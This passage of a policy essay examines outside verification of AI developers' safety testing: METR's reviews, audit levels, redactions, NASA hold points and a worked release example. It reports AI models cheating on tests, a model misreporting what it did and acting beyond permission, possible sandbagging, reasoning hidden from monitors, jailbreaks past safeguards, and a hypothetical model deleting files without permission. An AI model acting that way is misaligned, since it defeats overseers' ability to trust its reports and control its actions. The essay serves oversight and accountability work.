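| 3, high | Several years | The internals of all models; any process, decision or relevant employee | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion by several parties |
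| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware; inspections at short notice by several teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at Level 1 and noted that some other fields would not call such work an audit. They expected Level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets. They roughly estimated that a Level 1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a Level 2 engagement $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

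A general assurance that testing is complete needs something like Level 2, where auditors see samples of the test logs. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at that level to be able to catch a company that publishes only its favourable results.

### When reviewers asked for details

Most of the published reviews come from METR. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before the model's release in August 2025, it also sent the company an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions its conclusions depended on. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR also had some evidence of its own, from using AI to review the model's reasoning. This review helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating.

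METR gave Anthropic a similar checklist and published the questions but not the answers. It asked Anthropic to confirm, for example, that it had not trained the model to hide a relevant ability, and that METR had enough access to get roughly the best performance seen inside the company. The answers are still only the developer's own statements, like the letter that managers sign for a financial auditor.

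METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. On the review's checklist, Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for suspicious reasoning may learn not to write it down, which makes monitoring its reasoning less useful. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

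The review lasted from 20 August to late October 2025. METR read the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and samples of test data. It also wanted to verify the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

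METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the issues. Much of the review's benefit therefore came from changes made before publication, which readers of the final report would not notice.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on Claude Opus 4.6, took about three weeks in February and March 2026, during which METR asked more than two dozen questions. One answer was related to whether testing was complete. Anthropic told METR privately that its scan for training environments that rewarded the model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Anthropic staff had done a basic check and found that the unscanned environments did not look more worrying than the others, which removed much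 of METR's concern. However, METR learned of the gap from Anthropic rather than by comparing a list of environments with a log of scans, so a company that hadn't noticed such a gap, or chose not to mention it, would probably have passed the review.

Anthropic also told METR that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model would probably score lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments.

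METR again agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a verifier can't have before a release.

### The sixteenth answer

The clearest correction concerns a survey of 16 employees, which was Anthropic's main evidence in its February 2026 Risk Report that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The crucial question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three employees said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. After following up with those five, Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

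But one of the five had never directly said so, as Anthropic told METR in correspondence. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says a more accurate summary would be that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so in May 2026 it published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the correction. It recommended that readers use the first.

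METR didn't think that one answer out of 16 changed the conclusion, but it had more serious objections to the survey itself. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same option as one who put it at zero. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see", and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no particular reason to think the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them.

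In the first version, METR (2026) judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and the model's record in public use supported it. The headline "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would have been accurate but left out most of what METR found.

### Testing in the weeks before a release

Those reviews took weeks or months, and METR finished them after the models were on sale. Assessors have usually had less to work with before a release.

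In June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to quickly find a ceiling on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, but did not find one. Based on the available evidence, including a little information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in preview later that month, cheated too often for METR to measure it reliably. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to half. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. When METR excluded those attempts, it got 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400. METR (2026) considered none of these estimates robust, but still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the general trend in AI and benchmark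 scores that OpenAI had supplied.

In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had access to the model for 10 business days and ran a few tests of its own.

These three assessments correspond to Level 1 at best. They are useful as an informed second opinion on what the models can do, especially when METR explains why its own measurements failed. But METR's accounts of them don't describe any comparison of the developer's test plan with its run logs, so they are not evidence that either company finished its planned tests.

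Government institutes have also focused on running their own tests. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release. The American testers got past the Claude model's built-in safeguards in most cases, using jailbreaks that were already public. This was a robustness assessment in the Forum's terms, as was the UK institute's work on Astra. Such an assessment can show that a safeguard is weak even if the developer's records are perfect.

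The US government had a more direct effect on the release of GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch, and at the government's request began with a limited preview for a small group of partners. Showing officials this information lets them influence a release, but it doesn't by itself involve checking whether the developer's account of its testing is true.

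### More access and more redactions

Developers gave METR more access during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes how the four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. In October METR also published a review that found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. That month Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

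The new access led to a disagreement over Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in the pace of AI progress because of AI's own contribution to research. In the public version of the report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

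The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers could reasonably have taken it to mean that the threshold was not close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

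Readers can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

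Developers have had some control over the text of nearly all these reviews:

| Subject of METR's review | Developer's power over the text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it | No change to conclusions or tone |
| Sabotage by Opus 4 (October 2025) | Anthropic reviewed it before publication | No changes |
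| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Anthropic could redact or veto it | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
| Automated research (May 2026) | Anthropic could redact or veto it | No redactions |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Anthropic could edit METR's draft | METR approved the final wording |
| Misalignment (October 2026) | Anthropic could redact or veto it | Minor changes, none to the conclusions |
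| Speed of research at Anthropic (November 2026) | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

The misalignment review was the least extensive of the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms they had agreed to before the October announcement.

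A veto matters even if it is never used, because a reviewer who knows about it may write more cautiously. METR has said that it wants to limit developers to redactions, and the November terms moved toward that. They also let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted text. Those terms are better than a veto, even though Anthropic removed more text under them. The earlier reviews contained fewer secrets, so Anthropic had little reason to cut them.

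Redaction would be less of a problem when checking that testing is complete. To confirm that Example AI ran all 40 tests on build 4.0.17, a verifier needs to see a lot of confidential material but doesn't have to publish any of it. Judging how much AI is speeding up a company's research requires interpretation, so readers lose more when they can't see the evidence. Both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain about that question.

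### False confidence, leaks and too few reviewers

A weak review could do more harm than no review. If Example AI's staff take less care because they expect an outsider to find their mistakes, the share of true claims might fall from 90% to 85%. If the verifier then catches only a fifth of false claims, a confirmed claim would be 88% likely to be true, compared with 90% for a claim made when no review was expected. METR wrote that the public should not take its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as "robust formal oversight", and pointed out that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

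That argument supports describing reviews accurately rather than abandoning them. Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure because METR asked a further question, and METR's questions would have been just as useful if nobody had called the result an audit. A developer that cites a review should state in the same sentence how long the reviewers had and whether they saw the logs, so that readers don't mistake the review for a full audit. For example, it could write, "METR assessed the model in 10 business days, mainly from information we supplied."

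Developers also worry that deep access will leak their secrets or help someone steal a model. Outside evaluators are obvious targets for attackers, and METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident.

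Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices it issues. They also want test environments that stop the company from watching the auditors' tests, since it could otherwise prepare for the next round. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried secure enclaves for this purpose, but only on small systems not in commercial use. On-site work is slower and more expensive, but companies already accept similar arrangements for financial auditors and potential buyers. A verifier can also check that testing was completed without obtaining the model's weights, the most valuable secret, if it can calculate their fingerprint on the developer's machines. It would still need the job logs, and Anthropic considers information about computing and training commercially sensitive.

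The shortage of reviewers may be the hardest of these problems to solve quickly. The Frontier Model Forum writes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models. METR produced most of the reviews described here, so any type of problem it tends to miss could go unnoticed in several developers' reviews. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

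Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors for subjects they don't know well. Dividing the work by difficulty would also help, because far more people can compare a test plan with a job log than can judge, as METR's researchers do, whether a model could automate research or is hiding its abilities. Two auditors and an engineer could probably check all 40 of Example AI's tests for missing runs within a week, and call in a virologist only for biology results that looked odd.

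## Holding a release until the check is done

Suppose Example AI releases its model to the public on a Monday and the auditors finish that Friday. They find that staff never tested whether the model would help someone make a nerve agent. The company can still run the test and withdraw the model if it fails, and a regulator can fine the company, but nobody can take back the answers users have already received. If the company had published the model's weights for anyone to download, it couldn't withdraw the model either.

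The threat of a fine prevents some false claims that testing is complete, because it gives developers a reason not to lie. It does less to prevent honest mistakes, since a company that believes it ran the test sees no reason to fear an audit. To keep a mistake from reaching users, someone has to find it before launch and have the power to delay the launch.

A hold point is a stage where work must stop until a named party not doing the work has signed. On a building site, an inspector checks the steel reinforcement before the builder pours concrete over it. In an AI release, the verifier would sign before the developer makes the model available. A meeting where anyone may object is weaker, because people who never read the file approve the release by keeping quiet.

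### Each release or once a year

Between June and September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and two more GPT-6 models, and it planned another for October, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). An auditor who visited every January would have examined all of these at once, about seven months after the first was released.

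Annual audits, which Illinois has chosen, are better suited to checking things that change slowly, such as who can edit the logs and whom the records keeper reports to. An annual auditor can also compare several releases and may notice that staff cut the same slow test short every time. The verifier of a single release has only days, and works faster if an annual auditor has already established that the logs are trustworthy. But only the release check can stop a particular model from being released, so for the most capable models it matters more than the annual audit.

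### The certificates for Challenger

Before each space shuttle flight, contractors and NASA managers certified in writing, level by level, that their part of the vehicle was ready. Challenger went through this process before its launch on 28 January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint worked less well in the cold.

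The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called the decision to launch "flawed". The people who made it did not know about recent problems with the O-rings. They also did not know that Thiokol, which made the boosters, had at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C), or that its engineers still objected after their managers reversed that advice. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

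According to Teitel's History.com article on the Challenger accident, the O-ring problem was missing from all the flight-readiness documents. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had minimised the problem in briefings and reports to its managers as it grew worse. The final decision-makers therefore had a hold point, but they relied on summaries from people below them who had already explained the problem away. A verifier who signs an AI release after a slide presentation is in a similar position. Sending the verifier every unresolved objection in the objector's own words would help.

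Rockwell, another contractor, had worried about ice on the launch pad, but NASA's decision-makers did not clearly understand its concern. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported that the commission's chairman, William Rogers, complained that many people had in effect voted "maybe". Rogers thought the process should make people take a stand and keep a record of it. A verifier's form should therefore accept only a signature or written reasons for withholding it.

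### An authority outside the shuttle programme

In February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. Its *CAIB recommendations* (2003) called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority to take charge of technical requirements and all waivers, which are permissions to fly despite an unmet requirement.

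Under the proposed duties, as reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the authority would be the only body able to grant waivers, would decide what counted as an anomaly, and would "independently verify launch readiness". NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters, according to Warwick in FlightGlobal.

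The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had a historical reason to insist on separate funding. It recounted that NASA's reliability office in the early 1960s depended on the human spaceflight programme for its money, and had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963. The power to define an anomaly is just as relevant to AI, because a product team that decides which transcripts count as serious findings can keep the list of unresolved findings empty.

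The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to have a detailed plan for an independent technical authority before flying again, but did not require NASA to finish setting it up by then. NASA created an Independent Technical Authority in its chief engineer's office, which took technical requirements out of the shuttle managers' direct control. The task group that assessed NASA's return to flight thought this met the board's intent, according to a status report on SpaceRef. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center to do independent tests, analysis and reviews. A more critical assessment, also on SpaceRef, praised the workforce but found that shortfalls in leadership had made the return to flight slower and more expensive than necessary.

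In June 2006, under the new arrangement, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because they were still worried about foam damage. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that foam damage would endanger the vehicle more than the crew, who could shelter on the space station. The shuttle flew in July and landed safely, though one safe landing doesn't show that he was right. The two officials' objections reached the person making the decision, unlike those raised before the Challenger launch, but the officials could not stop the launch.

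### Models that keep changing

A shuttle on the launch pad changes little from day to day, but an AI developer can retrain its model over a weekend. If it does, the verifier's sign-off on Friday's build does not apply to the build that has replaced it by Monday.

Developers also adjust safeguards until shortly before release. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, but also that it was "performing a new wave of red-teaming". It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company performed new rounds of this testing. The new wave may have been an addition to a plan that staff had already completed. If it was part of the plan, the testing was unfinished on 1 September and a verifier should have refused to sign that day.

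OpenAI expected the safeguards to be more intrusive at launch than it wanted in the long run and planned to keep adjusting them, so a verifier's sign-off at launch would cover only the initial settings.

A hold point before public release comes too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The alignment evaluations that OpenAI's Astra models must now pass before staff can use them would be an earlier hold point if someone outside the team that wants to use the model had to sign off. An outside verifier can't attend every internal test, so a safety officer with no part in the project could sign at this stage, and the verifier could check those signatures later.

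A developer that waits may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. This encourages managers to treat the launch date as fixed and shorten the check to fit. They can reduce the problem by booking the verifier's time when they book computers for the training run. A rule that bound every developer would help more, because a voluntary one puts the most careful company at the greatest disadvantage.

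### Which changes reopen which tests

When a model changes after testing, the developer compares the version it wants to launch with the last version that went through the full test plan, and repeats every test whose result the differences could plausibly alter. This is a compromise between repeating the whole plan after every change, which would prevent any model from launching, and repeating nothing, which would let the developer test one model and release another. The developer and the verifier agree on the table below before testing starts, and somebody outside the team that wants the change decides doubtful cases.

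| Change since the last fully tested version | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| More training | All critical tests, every test of the behaviour the training was meant to change, and a random sample of the rest |
| Compression to cut running costs | All critical tests |
| A looser filter or refusal rule | Every safeguard test, including all jailbreaks found so far |
| A stricter filter | A short test that the other safeguards still work |
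| New tools, or more time for each task | Critical capability tests and all tests of the model working as an agent |
| Removal of a tool | The agent tests that used it |
| A fault in the test software | Every test that ran on the faulty software |
| A new price, name or page layout | None, if the fingerprints match |

The rule would have settled the argument over whether Google's existing evaluations covered its Deep Think mode. Because the mode gave the model more time to work, the rule would have reopened the critical capability tests, whichever model the mode ran on. It would also have made OpenAI repeat the HealthBench runs it had misconfigured for Astra, but only after someone noticed the fault.

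The developer has to compare against the last *fully tested* version because it could otherwise divide a large change into twenty small ones, each too minor to require retesting. The random sample is meant to catch unintended side effects of training, but it is a weak protection because a side effect may show up only in a test outside the sample.

The rule also takes a lot of staff time. If repeating the critical tests takes five days and engineers change the weights every week, the testers will do little else. Engineers would have to batch their changes and then stop making them, which they may resent. The rule might even discourage a late improvement to safety. If a model already on sale has an urgent problem, the developer should be able to tighten a filter immediately and test it afterwards.

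### Pressure and restraint at OpenAI

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. A safety employee who had recently resigned also said a fast-paced culture had increased the risk of failures, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026).

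The emails show that executives put the release date ahead of a specific warning about how staff were running the tests. Because the emails were about monitoring, they are not evidence that OpenAI skipped any test. The two employees could write to the company's leaders but could not delay the tests.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report published the next day (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone. But Zeff reports that it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

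The two models came only weeks apart, and OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet. A developer that reused GPT-6 Astra's alignment results for its successor, or repeated only the tests of abilities it had tried to improve, would have missed both problems. The retesting rule would catch them if the plan classified the tests of honesty and permission as critical.

OpenAI confirmed the decision one day before its annual developer conference, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The decision is more impressive because this was an awkward time to have no new flagship model. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the company had also paused training of its most advanced models the previous week, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions. Earlier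 in the summer, OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

The cancellation is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch when leaders take them seriously, but weaker evidence that they usually do. The public hears about a cancelled release only if the company announces it, and would probably never hear about a bad result that executives chose to ignore. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, welcomed the decision but argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. The same executives might decide differently when a competitor is about to launch.

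### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the US government a formal way to examine models before release. Under the order, officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.

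Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer three days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The arrangement covers hacking ability but not biology, manipulation or the other risks in a developer's safety framework. It also doesn't involve comparing the developer's test plan with its logs.

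The order creates no power to stop a release. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The law firm WilmerHale also concludes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the government gets no veto over launches. If the NSA finds on day 29 that a model can hack into power stations, the order does not prevent the developer from launching it on day 31.

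The government does have informal influence. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a developer that stays out faces no penalty but may be at a disadvantage in winning federal contracts. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 is one example of this influence. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google has said it gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

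Outsiders can't tell how well the arrangement works because the White House has kept the framework secret. In August an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all the models" but did not disclose whether any company had given it an unreleased one (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). Customers won't learn which tests the government ran or what counted as a pass (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The framework also reportedly excludes models with downloadable weights, which are the hardest to withdraw after a mistake.

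On 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both models off for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It had released Fable to the public that same week, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The episode shows that the government can halt a leading model within hours, but it used a power designed for another purpose and acted after the launch.

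### One release from plan to launch

Example AI is preparing its next model, Example-5. Its safety testing plan has 200 tests, 12 of them critical. A levy-funded pool has assigned a verifier with a team of four, including a biologist. Example AI has agreed not to launch the model without the verifier's signature. Times in the table are in working days.

| Days | Responsible | Work |
|---|---|---|
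| 1–4 | Verifier | Lists the risks and critical tests it would expect, before seeing the plan |
| 5 | Head of safety | Compares the two lists, fixes the plan and files its fingerprint with an outside registry |
| 6–40 | Testers and an outside laboratory | Run all 200 tests on build 5.0 |
| 41 | Records keeper | Closes the logs and seals the developer's scores in the registry |
| 41–47 | Verifier | Marks the critical tests without seeing those scores, and checks the logs |
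| 48 | Verifier and head of safety | Open the scores and compare them |
| 49–52 | Engineers | Retrain the model to fix a failure, producing build 5.1 |
| 53–57 | Testers | Repeat the tests that the change has reopened |
| 58–60 | Verifier | Checks the repeated tests and signs |
| 61 | Chief executive | Approves the release in writing |
| 62 | Verifier and release engineer | Match the live system's fingerprint to the signed build, then launch |

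Example AI had marked 11 tests as critical. The verifier's first list also includes a test that the company had classed as ordinary, which checks whether the model tries to switch off its own monitoring. The head of safety agrees to upgrade it, bringing the number of critical tests to 12.

On day 41 a short program compares all 200 test numbers with the job logs and finds a job for each. The verifier then examines all 12 critical tests in full, and a random 48 of the other 188. A sample of 48 is enough, by the sampling formula for missing tests, for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty test if ten are faulty. The 60 examinations take three hours each, or 180 hours in total, which four people can fit into seven days. The verifier also asks the outside laboratory directly what it tested and when.

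In one of the 48 tests, the model attempted each task once instead of the planned ten times. The verifier uses a program to count the attempts in every log and finds two more tests with the same fault. Staff repeat all three tests on build 5.0 while the engineers retrain the model.

The more serious problem is in a critical test with 400 jailbreak prompts, where the plan allows at most 6 harmful answers. Example AI's graders count 5, so the model would have passed on their count alone, but the verifier, marking blind, counts 9. On day 48 the company shows that one of the 9 contains only textbook material. The verifier accepts this, but the remaining 8 still exceed the limit.

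After engineers retrain the model for four days, the retesting rule reopens the 12 critical tests, 25 ordinary tests of safeguards, and a random 20 of the remaining 163. One critical test is a seven-week laboratory study, which nobody can repeat in a week, so the plan allows a substitute in which both the old and new builds answer 2,000 biology questions. The old laboratory result stands if the new build scores no more than three points higher, and it scores one point higher. This is weaker evidence than a new study, and the verifier will have to disclose that.

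Build 5.1 passes the jailbreak test with 3 harmful answers. But in another critical test, it deletes files without permission in 2 of 500 simulated office tasks, and the plan allows none. Build 5.0 did not do this in the same test. The engineers can't find the cause. The retraining may have caused the fault, or build 5.0 may have had it too, since a fault that occurs on average once in 250 tasks has about a one-in-seven chance of not appearing in 500.

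The head of safety decides to launch with file deletion switched off, citing the rule in the safety framework that allows a restricted release. Testers repeat the office tasks without the tool, and the model finds no way around the restriction. The finding stays open because the same unknown cause might show up somewhere else. On day 60 the verifier signs this conclusion:

> In our opinion, Example AI ran all 200 tests in its plan on build 5.0 and repeated 56 of the 57 tests that its retesting rule required on build 5.1. It replaced the remaining test, a laboratory study, with a comparison using biology questions. We examined the 12 critical tests and 48 others in full. One serious finding is unresolved. Build 5.1 deleted files without permission, and nobody has established why. The company will launch with file deletion disabled. We have not judged whether the model is safe.

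The verifier's own work delayed the launch by 11 days, from day 41 through day 48 and from day 58 through day 60. Fixing and retesting the model took another nine days, which Example AI would have needed anyway if its own graders had marked the answers correctly.

### Which false claims the check would catch

| If Example AI had falsely claimed that... | Would the verifier find out? |
|---|---|
| It ran all 200 tests, when one had no run | Yes, unless someone forged a log |
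| The laboratory finished its study | Yes, because the laboratory would tell the verifier |
| The model passed a critical test, when the graders had missed harmful answers | Probably, through blind marking |
| The tested build was the one it launched | Yes, from the fingerprints |
| It finished testing before the approval | Yes, from the dates |
| It scored every ordinary test correctly, when three were wrong | 59% chance |
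| It scored every ordinary test correctly, when one was wrong | 26% chance |
| Retraining did no harm elsewhere, when it had spoiled one of the 163 remaining tests | 12% chance |
| It made no other runs, when staff had used computers outside the logs | No, unless someone reported it |
| The safeguards were unchanged a month after launch | No, because the last check was on launch day |

The percentages assume that the verifier notices a fault whenever it examines the affected test. They are low for single faults in ordinary tests, so the developer should class a test as critical if one wrong result could hide a severe risk.

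The check would also miss a forgery if the testers and the records keeper worked together to write transcripts that matched invented job logs. It would miss a risk that neither the developer nor the verifier had thought of, and a model that behaved well only because it recognised the tests. It would not prevent an accident on day 20, when the testers were already running build 5.0 and the verifier had not yet examined any results. Preventing that would require an earlier hold point inside the company.

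### Veto, explanation, stages or penalties

Example AI agreed to wait for a signature. Other arrangements would give the verifier less power, and each has something to recommend it.

A binding veto is the only arrangement that works when managers have already decided to launch. Thiokol's engineers correctly advised against launching Challenger but had no power to stop it. Anthropic has supported a form of veto even though it would be subject to one. After the June directive, it wrote that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a fair and transparent legal process, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A verifier with a veto may refuse too often, because people will blame it for a disaster but rarely for a delay. If developers release 24 major models a year, 90% of their claims are true, and the verifier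 wrongly rejects a tenth of the true ones, it will needlessly delay about two models a year. Letting developers appeal quickly to someone else would shorten these delays.

Under publish-or-explain, the developer may launch without the signature, but must publish the verifier's objection and its own reasons on the same day. This is faster, needs no new regulator and leaves responsibility with the people who make the decision. It resembles what happened at NASA in 2006, when two officials put their objections on record and the administrator had to answer them. A company would think hard before launching if it faced the headline "verifier found no record of test 27". However, users would still be exposed to any problems test 27 might have revealed, and the developer could claim that its reasons were confidential.

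Staged release is most useful for problems that tests can't reveal. A developer gives the model to a small group, watches what happens, and widens access if nothing goes wrong. A mistake then affects fewer people, and the developer can still withdraw the model. OpenAI did this with Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, giving a small group of testers access before expanding it for defenders. But a small group may include someone who wants to misuse the model, and managers may widen access on a set date regardless of what they have seen. Each expansion should therefore have its own hold point. Staging is of little use for downloadable weights, because the first group can copy them.

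An audit after launch, with penalties, does not delay the release. The auditor has months instead of days and can study how people used the model as well as how staff tested it. This is probably the best choice for a minor update to a weak model, where a week's delay would do more harm than any likely mistake. It is a poor choice for the nerve-agent test, since no fine would undo the harm. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight, and penalties at least meet that objection.

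For the most capable models, a narrow veto is probably best. The verifier could block a launch if a critical test had no valid run, the build was the wrong one, or the developer had left a serious finding off the list. These are mostly matters of fact, so the veto would be hard to abuse and appeals could be quick. Disagreements about whether a result was acceptable would fall under publish-or-explain, because the verifier has no better claim than the developer to decide how much risk the public should bear.

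A developer could agree by contract not to release a model until the verifier has finished its check. It could configure its systems to require two cryptographic keys to publish a model, and give one to the verifier. But the developer could also end the contract and remove the two-key requirement, so a voluntary veto is least reliable when the developer is under heavy pressure to launch.

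## What laws and agreements require, and the penalties for false claims

A developer can't cancel a legal requirement for outside verification the way it can cancel a contract with a verifier. As of December 2026, no American law in force requires developers to let an outsider check their safety testing. Illinois has passed a law requiring such checks, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

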